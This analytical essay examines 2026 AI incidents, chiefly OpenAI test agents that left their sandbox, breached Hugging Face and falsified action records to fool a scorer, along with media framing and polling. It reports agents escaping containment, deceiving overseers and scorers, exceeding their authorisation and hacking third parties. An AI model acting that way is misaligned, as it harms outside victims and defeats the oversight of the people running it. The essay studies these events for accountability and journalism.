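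If one of the banks later suffers a serious attack, shareholders could claim that its directors ignored a red flag, which can make directors of Delaware companies personally liable. Investors could claim that the bank broke a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule by failing to disclose a material risk. The Federal Trade Commission or a private plaintiff could argue that the bank's security was unreasonable given what the bank had heard. The outcome of each dispute might depend on what Bessent and Powell said, which the parties would have to reconstruct from memory and news reports.

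These lawsuits are hypothetical, and no court has ruled on whether such a warning counts as a red flag. The worry about reconstruction is more concrete. Eight days after the meeting, a memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), cited news reports as its source for the meeting's purpose.

The article proposes a modest remedy in which regulators would say in advance what kind of threat justifies a meeting and who must attend. After the meeting, they would send a confidential written summary, which each institution would pass to its board's risk committee and act on. One of the article's precedents is weaker than it suggests. After the 2021 attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline, the Transportation Security Administration issued written security directives and then had to revise them over two years,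 so issuing written instructions quickly does not guarantee that they will be good.

Officials have reasons to prefer a conversation to a written record. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in May that discussions of this kind were "extremely beneficial" to protecting the banking system. A private meeting is quick to arrange, and people may speak more freely about weaknesses that attackers could still exploit. The article also acknowledges that lawyers can demand written records in court and that a record can constrain a regulator in later cases. But it argues that without a record, each bank's lawyers will write their own version, which regulators cannot see or correct.

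Canada's experience supports both sides. Its regulator emailed the warning, so every recipient had the same text, and a reporter later obtained it, as an American official might fear. But the Canadian authorities redacted parts of the email before releasing it, so disclosure did not have to reveal everything. The case for secrecy is a good reason to delay publishing such a briefing, but not to go without a record, particularly when Anthropic had publicly announced the model's abilities the same day. A written summary could also have gone to the smaller banks, which were not at the meeting and, as Bowman noted, were worried about access to the model too.

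## Loss of control and the word "rogue"

The bank regulators mainly feared what criminals might do with a powerful model. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 raised a different fear, because nobody had told them to do so. Many news stories said the agents had "gone rogue", while researchers and officials spoke of a "loss of control". Loss of control has a definition that readers can check against the events. Some journalists want their colleagues to stop using "rogue", which has several meanings.

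### The UN panel's definition

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". The paper is by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed to assess AI. The word "reliably" is important because people may stop a system once through luck and still have no dependable way to stop it again. The definition does not require hostility, consciousness or any particular amount of harm.

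Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, named three conditions that together can produce loss of control: the system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings give it the opportunity. Bengio said that all three had come together at OpenAI that summer. But staff might still stop a system in time when all three are present, so the breach counts as loss of control only if it also meets the definition.

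Other researchers treat loss of control as a matter of degree. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades it by how severe it is and how long it lasts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes warning levels from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of the means of control. Grades are useful because the panel's definition covers both an agent that escapes its restrictions for an afternoon and one that nobody can ever switch off.

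### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had to attack target software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks, to measure the models' full ability. It had not given the agents direct access to the internet and had intended them to work separately.

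OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. Scrutiny that begins at launch would not have reached that model. The other model involved, OpenAI's commercial GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. Senator Josh Hawley, who is investigating the breach, wrote that the internal model was involved in 95% of the attack activity (MeriTalk, 2026).

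The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed that it was responsible on 21 July.

The scale became public on 26 August, when two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents handed out assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. The researchers think the agents together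 reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached.

Because of a mistake in the test, many of the agents had received impossible tasks. They soon worked out what the flags were, but their written reasoning shows they assumed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

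The agents had left their test environment to do this, and they hid some of their conduct. The investigators found small-scale falsification of action records in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. In the cases they saw, the agents reasoned only about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. That is less serious than trying to deceive OpenAI's staff, but the staff would have been reading the same falsified records.

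Wijk and colleagues had better access than outside evaluators usually get, with six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, and they could not run the main model. They also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

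The known damage was limited. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The only customer content involved was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories.

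### Whether OpenAI lost control

Two of Bengio's conditions, capability and opportunity, are easy to establish. The agents were capable enough to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They had the opportunity because their environment had reduced safeguards, a shared internal service they could misuse, and monitoring that was too slow.

The misaligned goal is more debatable. According to the panel's brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the agents pursued a goal developers "had not assigned", namely cheating on the evaluation. One could reply that OpenAI had set them to score well and they merely chose forbidden means. OpenAI's own inquiry partly supports this reply, as it found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training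 then reinforced it. But misalignment covers unintended means as well as unintended aims, and the agents' reasoning shows that the conflict with their instructions was not just a misunderstanding, since one agent wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on.

The attack fits the definition in that nobody directed it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* states that no human directed the individual steps, and OpenAI writes of dangerous actions "that no human directed".

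OpenAI's attempts to constrain the agents failed more than once. On 5 July its staff found signs of a serious compromise, took the affected service offline and closed the known routes, which also wiped an earlier message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board and a new way onto the internet.

The evidence on whether the agents could be stopped is mixed. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, and OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on 19 July, after noticing what was happening. It could do this because the models were still running on its own computers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI. But OpenAI could not stop the attack until it knew about it, and during those days the agents also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

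In the panel's sense, OpenAI lost control of these agents from about 8 to 19 July and then regained it. This was a real loss of control, but its consequences were modest. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell claimed in November that the agents "took control of a large part of OpenAI". OpenAI's account, which describes one compromised research cluster, does not fully support that claim.

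80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* presents the breach and later incidents as evidence that people are losing control of AI agents in general, while acknowledging that none has yet caused significant damage. A single episode is weak evidence of a trend. The UN panel is more careful. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it refuses to treat the successful shutdown as evidence that people will keep control of more capable agents. METR's inquiry cannot settle the matter because it did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

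### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* reports that Anthropic reviewed its own security tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which Claude models had got out of their test environments. These were the misconfigured exercises in which the models broke into three organisations. Anthropic later identified the model that had published the malicious software package as Claude Mythos 5, which it had released only to vetted organisations.

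The human error is plainer in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's. Somebody had left a connection open, and the models had been told it did not exist. OpenAI's agents found their own way out of an environment that staff had tried to seal. The agents also had different grounds for thinking an attack was acceptable. Anthropic's models had been falsely assured that their targets were simulated, although they disregarded evidence to the contrary. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway, partly from a general tendency to help their "peers".

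On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported what it called unprecedented "autonomy and deception" by Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Sol, models the companies had already launched in some form. In the most serious case, Mythos used fake accounts imitating real people to get into a service for attempted cyberattacks, then tried to hide what it had done. The institute said nobody had specifically prompted this.

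Meta disclosed the next day that one of its models had breached another company's systems during an evaluation by the testing firm Irregular. Anadolu's account does not give the model's name or instructions, and it mentions no damage beyond the breach.

Google's case, in which Gemini hacked three companies, is harder to compare with the others. Gemini is a family of models, many of them on public sale, so the name doesn't show whether Google had launched the version under test. The word "hacked" also doesn't show how much harm the model did, or whether anyone had told it that the companies were off limits.

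Such behaviour can also occur outside security tests. Anadolu also describes an Australian man who reportedly asked an agent to get him into a popular Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. The harm was trivial, but nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal was more serious.

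### The case against "rogue"

The word "rogue" spread quickly. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the word to the company, but the written disclosure does not contain it. OpenAI had called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident".

The objections came from several directions. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) dismissed the word as clickbait that obscures important issues, though the article took the incidents themselves seriously. Davis (2026), in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, an opinion article for the trade magazine Editor and Publisher, argued that describing machines in human terms can exaggerate the threat. Anika Collier Navaroli made a fuller case in the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026), as did a column in the Los Angeles Times, *No, AI bots won’t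 extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To say that an agent "went rogue" is to say that it meant to defy the people in charge of it.
2. AI systems have no intentions, so the description is false.
3. People at the company created the conditions for the breach and could have prevented it.
4. Readers who blame the machine will overlook those people.

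Journalists should therefore drop the word and write about what the company and its staff did.

The word "rogue" may not always imply intent. Sailors use it of waves, for example. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the breach an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", and stresses that the agents acted without any human's knowledge or approval. That claim is about supervision, and it is true of the attack. Others define the term much more narrowly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as in this case, and a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

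The experts Anadolu interviewed disagreed along similar lines. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, cautioned against treating every such incident as "rogue AI", because the science-fiction scenario of uncontrollable machines has not happened. The security expert Bruce Schneier instead pointed to the growing number of incidents.

So the same breach is "rogue" in one sense but not in another, and someone reading a headline cannot tell which sense the writer meant. This ambiguity seems a better reason to avoid the word than the one the critics give.

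Talking about an AI agent's goals is useful even if machines have no intentions. The Associated Press supports the view that they have none. Its September guidance to journalists, cited by Navaroli, said that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". But when OpenAI's staff closed the agents' first routes to the internet, the agents found others within days. Software with an ordinary fault does not search for a workaround once somebody has fixed the fault. To predict what the agents would do next, an engineer needed to know what they were working towards. The UN panel's brief makes a related point, that greater competence eliminates random mistakes but can make a system better at pursuing a bad goal.

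Navaroli's own comparison illustrates the difficulty, since it rests partly on motivation, which the critics say machines lack. She likens the agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi, having learned on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. She writes that the child had not gone wild or escaped containment, but had good pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation".

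The critics' strongest argument is about human failings. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Another team had seen signs of the same behaviour in late May. OpenAI says its leaders did not grasp the significance of these signs and concedes that, with hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response.

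Hawley went further, writing that OpenAI knew its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. METR's report does not establish this because it did not cover OpenAI's earlier decisions. The technical report shows that some staff knew about the message board, but not that anyone foresaw an attack on another company.

OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' skill, but it left in place the controls that were supposed to isolate them. It accepts that the monitoring it uses for its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The Los Angeles Times column overstates the case when it says that OpenAI, to see what would happen, switched off guardrails that would have prevented the hack.

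The column also claims that the systems were "still under their handlers' control". That cannot be right for 11 to 13 July, when OpenAI's staff did not know that their agents were inside Hugging Face. The column quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". Her claim is safer, because those humans can be to blame even if nobody was in control.

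The critics offer little evidence on whether the word leads readers to overlook the company. Hawley is at least one counterexample. He used "rogue" freely in his letter to OpenAI, but he also asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue" and demanded the company's records.

More formal language can have the same fault that critics see in "rogue". A few days before OpenAI's disclosure, Salvaggio (2026) complained in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's preliminary report relied on a definition of AI that left out the people responsible for it. The report's definition of loss of control arguably has a similar problem, because saying that people "cannot" stop a system leaves open whether they had taken reasonable care to make sure they could.

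### Negligence and loss of control in one event

An incident can involve both negligence and loss of control, though much of the dispute assumes that one has to choose between them. Both can be present because negligence depends on what people should have done beforehand, and loss of control on what they were able to do at the time. A driver who ignores worn brakes and then cannot stop on a hill has been negligent and has also lost control of the car. The negligence explains the loss of control and does not show that the car was under control all along.

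The breach fits that pattern. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, connected them to a shared service with weaknesses, and resumed testing before it understood what they had been doing. The agents then took a long series of steps that nobody had ordered, and OpenAI did not stop them for about eleven days. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI was legally negligent. The UN panel sees both problems too. It calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", but is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly break safety instructions.

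The two readings point to different repairs. If carelessness alone caused the breach, stronger sandboxes and faster alarms would be enough. The security specialist Joshua Saxe told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, though he acknowledged that he did not know the details of OpenAI's set-up. Recorded Future, a security company, likewise called the breach a governance failure and noted that human hackers already use most of the same techniques. But researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The events of 5 to 8 July partly support them, because OpenAI had already tightened its security once and the agents still behaved as if they wanted the same thing.

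OpenAI is attempting both kinds of repair. It has promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, along with stricter requirements for how models behave throughout their development. A reporter can describe both problems in one sentence without the disputed word "rogue", for example by writing that OpenAI's agents hacked another company, unprompted, during a test that OpenAI had failed to contain.

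## What studies of coverage and public opinion show

Critics of the word "rogue" assume that a journalist's choice of words changes what readers think. Communication researchers have studied such effects for decades, and several teams have recently measured what news outlets publish about AI. Most of the articles they examined predate the agent launches of 2025 and 2026, so their results mostly describe how newsrooms covered AI before those launches.

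### Framing, agenda-setting and the hype cycle

Framing is the choice of which aspects of an event to stress in a news story, which affects how readers understand it. The idea goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman's *Frame Analysis* (1974), which described frames as the schemes of interpretation people use to make sense of events. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans apply the idea to AI, describing "framing contests" in which professionals, users and journalists each promote their preferred frame. The Hugging Face breach set off such a contest. A reporter could accurately tell it as a story about escaping machines, a careless company or a hacked business.

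Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people consider important, whatever their opinion of them. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the effect in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign and compared their answers with the news available to them. The two matched closely, but this does not show which came first, since editors may have been covering what already worried voters.

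In the Columbia Journalism Review in 2023, Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, described a version of the "hype cycle" for news coverage. A new technology first raises all kinds of expectations. Coverage then splits into predictions of catastrophe and predictions of utopia, and after a few months reporters turn to the technology's effects and interest fades. Simon was describing a common pattern rather than a fixed rule, and the magazine saw little sign of interest fading six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Frontier models may fit the pattern badly because a company often launches the next one before those few months have passed.

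### Who leads the coverage, and its tone

Companies have long supplied much of the news about AI. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reviewed the research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. In the institute's 2018 study of British media, nearly 60% of articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found few critical voices, and a review of 30 studies found that most reported largely positive evaluations of AI.

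Most of this work predates generative AI, as Nielsen notes. Company-led news is not necessarily reassuring. For example, the May 2025 headlines about blackmail came from Anthropic's own system card.

Newspapers had become more ambivalent by the time ChatGPT arrived. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. The researchers found less simple hype than critics had alleged. All three newspapers tended to treat AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, and compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães still faults the journalists because he thinks treating AI as inevitable served the large technology companies and left too little room for people who wanted to resist it. The study ends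 before agents were a public issue.

Piper and Pearman (2026) compared the tone of coverage across regions in *The Many Morals of AI*. They collected 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000 turned up in the same search but were mainly about something else, and served as a comparison. The researchers used two language models to write out the moral of each article and reduce it to a few keywords. They then sorted the keywords into "caution" (such as risk, safety and accountability) and "innovation" (such as growth, progress and efficiency).

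North American articles about AI had a 33.1% probability of being negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. But the North American comparison articles were even more likely to be negative, at 40.8%. Piper and Pearman therefore attribute much of the caution in North American AI coverage to the general negativity of North American news. When they adjusted for tone, North America's lead in cautionary morals fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0.

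That explanation has two weaknesses. In the prompts in the paper's appendix, the researchers asked the models how a story represented AI, not how negative the story was overall. If they used those prompts for the comparison articles too, as the paper implies, the 40.8% reflects passing remarks about AI and is a poor measure of the general mood of the news. The adjustment is also flawed, because stories that are negative about AI will usually have a cautionary moral, and adjusting for how they represent AI removes much of what the researchers wanted to explain. The simpler finding, that North American outlets were more cautious about AI than the others, does not depend on this explanation, but it comes from a small selection of outlets, with only two from China, one of them the state-run China Daily.

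### Which risks make the news

A cautious story might concern job losses, fraud or an agent that nobody can stop. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) separated such topics in 12,385 articles that reported harms from AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model summarised the harms and sorted them into seven categories from the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. On a sample of 300 harms, its choices agreed well with those of the researchers. These are the shares of articles that mentioned each of the two leading categories; one article could count towards both.

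| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Misuse by malicious actors |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% |

"AI system safety, failures and limitations", the category that would include an agent breaking out of a test, came well behind, at 20.0% in the United States and 21.4% in Israel, the highest share of the six. Even these figures are a poor measure of attention to agents, because the category also covers chatbots with weak guardrails.

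American outlets' coverage differed by political leaning. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2% from left-leaning ones. Discrimination or toxic content appeared in 36.1% of right-leaning articles and 24.9% of left-leaning ones, but the two groups raised different concerns. Under discrimination, right-leaning outlets complained of chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. On failures of the systems themselves, right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control, and left-leaning ones more about weak safeguards, though Allaham and colleagues illustrate this contrast with examples, not counts.

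Their software retrieved only 17.5% of the articles they had listed, partly because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free sites. Piper and Pearman included The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, so the two studies complement each other. Both samples end more than six months before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, so neither study can show how the press covered an autonomous agent.

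### Counting stories before and after a launch

The most direct way to measure a launch's effect on coverage is to count stories before and after it. Nobody appears to have published such a count for an autonomous agent, and the nearest equivalent is for ChatGPT. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) searched 18 free English-language news sites for the six months on either side of its launch on 30 November 2022. They found 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The monthly average rose from 132 before the launch to 842 after it, a little more than sixfold, although they call the increase tenfold in the abstract.

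The content changed as well. The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The researchers had two people read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it.

Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that the launch caused these changes, and the timing suggests it was not the only cause. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, online coverage picked up only in January and February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and Google announced a rival called Bard, so the later six months include several launches. The researchers also collected articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the rise may be exaggerated.

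Overlapping events would be a worse problem in 2026. Within nine days, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and Senator Hawley sent a letter about the July breach. A study that measured coverage of Astra by simply counting September stories that mention OpenAI would also count stories about the letter.

A useful count would start with a fixed list of outlets, including those behind paywalls, and take their articles from a news archive instead of a search engine. Researchers would count stories daily for perhaps two months before and after the launch and record whether the launch, a test result, an incident or an official's action prompted each one. At least two people would need to classify a sample independently to check that the categories were clear. Researchers would need to treat reprints of news agency stories separately, because 50 copies of one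 Reuters report show wide reach but not 50 decisions to investigate. They would also compare the rise in coverage with the existing trend and with launches that did not follow an incident. This would still not prove what caused each story, but it would distinguish interest in the new model from interest in an earlier breach.

### The missing follow-up

If the researchers kept counting for another six months, they could also test the common complaint that journalists stop covering a product after its launch. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says reporters seldom return to ask whether a product worked, whether people adopted it and what it cost them. Those questions take longer to answer, and by then reporters have another launch to cover.

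Porto blames the pace of releases, tight budgets and a market that rewards novelty. Charlie Warzel, who writes about technology for The Atlantic, adds that journalists crowd around the same subjects because they see everyone in their social media feeds discussing something and feel that the whole world is discussing it. Simon told Straight Arrow News that reporters tend to accept developers' claims and concentrate on big releases, while underestimating the effects AI already has.

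These are the impressions of experienced observers, none of whom offers a count. The complaint probably fits product launches better than incidents. Reporters at Reuters and The Wall Street Journal kept investigating the 2026 breaches after the first disclosures. Victims and investigators keep producing news after a breach, whereas reporters have to find a reason to return to an uneventful launch.

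### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Americans were wary of AI throughout the year. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. The percentages depend heavily on which answers a poll offers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The rest were unsure or did not answer. In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, nearly everyone chose a side, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% calling it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Much of the 18-point difference between the negative figures could come from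 the form of the question rather than a change in opinion over the month.

Comparisons over time work best when a pollster repeats its own question. Quinnipiac University did so in March and September, before and after the summer's incidents. The March result is in Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and the September result is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The available polls on the speed of AI development come from different organisations and differ in wording: Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, a May survey by YouGov, and the AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

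| View | Before the July disclosures | After them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (Quinnipiac, March) | 53% (Quinnipiac, September) |
| AI is moving too fast | 63% (Pew, February); 71% (YouGov, May) | 64% (AP-NORC, October) |

The polls showed little or no change in opinion on these questions. The larger shifts came earlier. Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of people more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It was 52% again in June 2026.

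Reuters/Ipsos polls recorded a rise in negative views from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest level since they began asking in March. But the September poll had a margin of error of three points. If the August poll was about as large, the margin of error on the change is roughly four points, so the rise could be due to chance.

Even after a summer of stories about rogue AI, 52% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll said, when asked to choose, that they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports the same order in a September survey of 2,051 adults. Misuse was also far more common than system failure in the older news sample. This similarity is consistent with agenda-setting, but it may also reflect people's greater experience with fraudsters than with runaway software.

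The autumn polls do not show whether the summer's coverage changed public opinion. Quinnipiac introduced its finding that 73% feared for human survival with a reference to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", but a single poll has no earlier result to compare with, and even a rise in concern would have several possible causes. People were also using AI at work, worrying about their jobs and arguing about data centres. The breaches might have alarmed them however journalists framed the news. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but people who were already worried may follow such news more closely.

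Flat poll results do not prove that coverage had no effect. Alarming stories may have made some people more worried while President Trump, who called the warnings a "hoax", made others less worried. Agenda-setting also concerns how important people think an issue is, which most of these questions did not measure. Someone who already thought in February that AI was moving too fast could give the same answer in October but care about it far more. AP-NORC came closer by asking about priorities, and about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. However, that figure cannot show a change without an earlier result for the same question.

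Researchers could isolate the effect of framing by giving randomly chosen groups the same account of the Hugging Face breach under different headlines, then asking who was to blame. One headline could say that AI agents "went rogue" and another that OpenAI had failed to contain a test. If the groups were large enough, a clear difference in their answers would very likely be due to the headline. To measure the effect of months of coverage, pollsters would have to interview the same people before and after, and record what they had read in between.

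## Whether companies' warnings are marketing

Much of the alarming language in news about AI comes from the companies that sell it. Anthropic itself published the blackmail results, and it also announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. Many critics conclude that such warnings are a kind of advertising. Their argument has four steps:

1. Saying that a product is dangerous is also a way of saying that it is powerful.
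2. The company gains customers, investors or favourable rules by saying it.
3. Nobody outside the company can check the claim.
4. Outsiders should therefore discount it.

ScheerPost's *The AI Mythos* (2026) points out that Ford's chief executive does not promote a new pickup truck by saying how many more people it will kill. Critics argue that AI companies can talk this way because they are selling a story about revolutionary power. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) calls the resulting gain in attention and valuation an "apocalypse premium".

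### False alarm, opportunism and distraction

People who call a warning marketing can mean different things. They may mean that it is a false alarm, because the model cannot do what the company says or is hardly more dangerous than older ones. They may accept that the danger is real but accuse the company of opportunism for publicising it for profit. Or they may object that talk of future catastrophe, true or not, distracts from harm that AI is doing now.

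The charges that a company's warning is false and that it is opportunistic need separate evidence. Tests of the model can refute the first charge but not the second, because a company can have a commercial motive for giving an accurate warning.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, uses history to argue that AI companies' warnings are a distraction. Tobacco executives agreed in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril says AI executives talk about future harm instead. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was repeating the words of an open letter on extinction by the heads of AI companies, and a few months later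 she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a research group critical of the industry, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She says the company's safety policy has always focused on distant catastrophes at the expense of harm from current products, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

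The order of events is suggestive, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, so officials may have changed their minds because the technology had changed. Future dangers also had not displaced present ones in the press. In Allaham and colleagues' sample, social and economic harm and misuse each came up more often than failures of the AI systems themselves. Kayser-Bril may still be right about legislators' attention, which is a separate matter.

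### The case against the Mythos announcement

Critics found their strongest evidence in Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, responded the next day with *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He objected that Anthropic had tested the model's attacks with an important defence switched off, that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. But he also thought the demonstration proved that governments and engineers had work to do, so he was accusing Anthropic of exaggerating a real danger.

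Anthropic's own figures support the first objection. In the Firefox test, the model fully succeeded 72% of the time, but nearly every success relied on two flaws that had already been fixed. When Anthropic removed those flaws, the model fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, focuses on earlier models. He cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws that researchers gave it. Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, had already found more than 500 previously unknown flaws. On one well-known cybersecurity benchmark, Opus scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, which Newport calls solid incremental progress.

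The size of that step depends on how one counts. By the same scores, the model failed about half as many tasks as before (16.9% against 33.4%), which would matter a good deal to anyone defending a network. The older results do show that some of this ability already existed, though many alarmed readers believed it had appeared suddenly.

The comparison with small models is weaker than it looks. Newport reports that the security researcher Stanislav Fort gave eight cheap, downloadable models a flaw that Anthropic had publicised in the operating system FreeBSD, and that all eight detected it. He also cites a similar finding by the chief executive of Hugging Face. A reader commented below the article that the chief executive was describing Fort's experiment, so Newport had counted it twice. The reader also quoted the experimenters' caveat that they had given the models the faulty piece of code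 directly, often with hints, and that the results were an upper bound on what the models could do by themselves. Mythos Preview had searched whole programs, which is much harder than spotting a flaw in code that has already been singled out. The experimenters anticipated this objection and argued that well-designed software can select the code to examine, but according to the reader they had not demonstrated that step.

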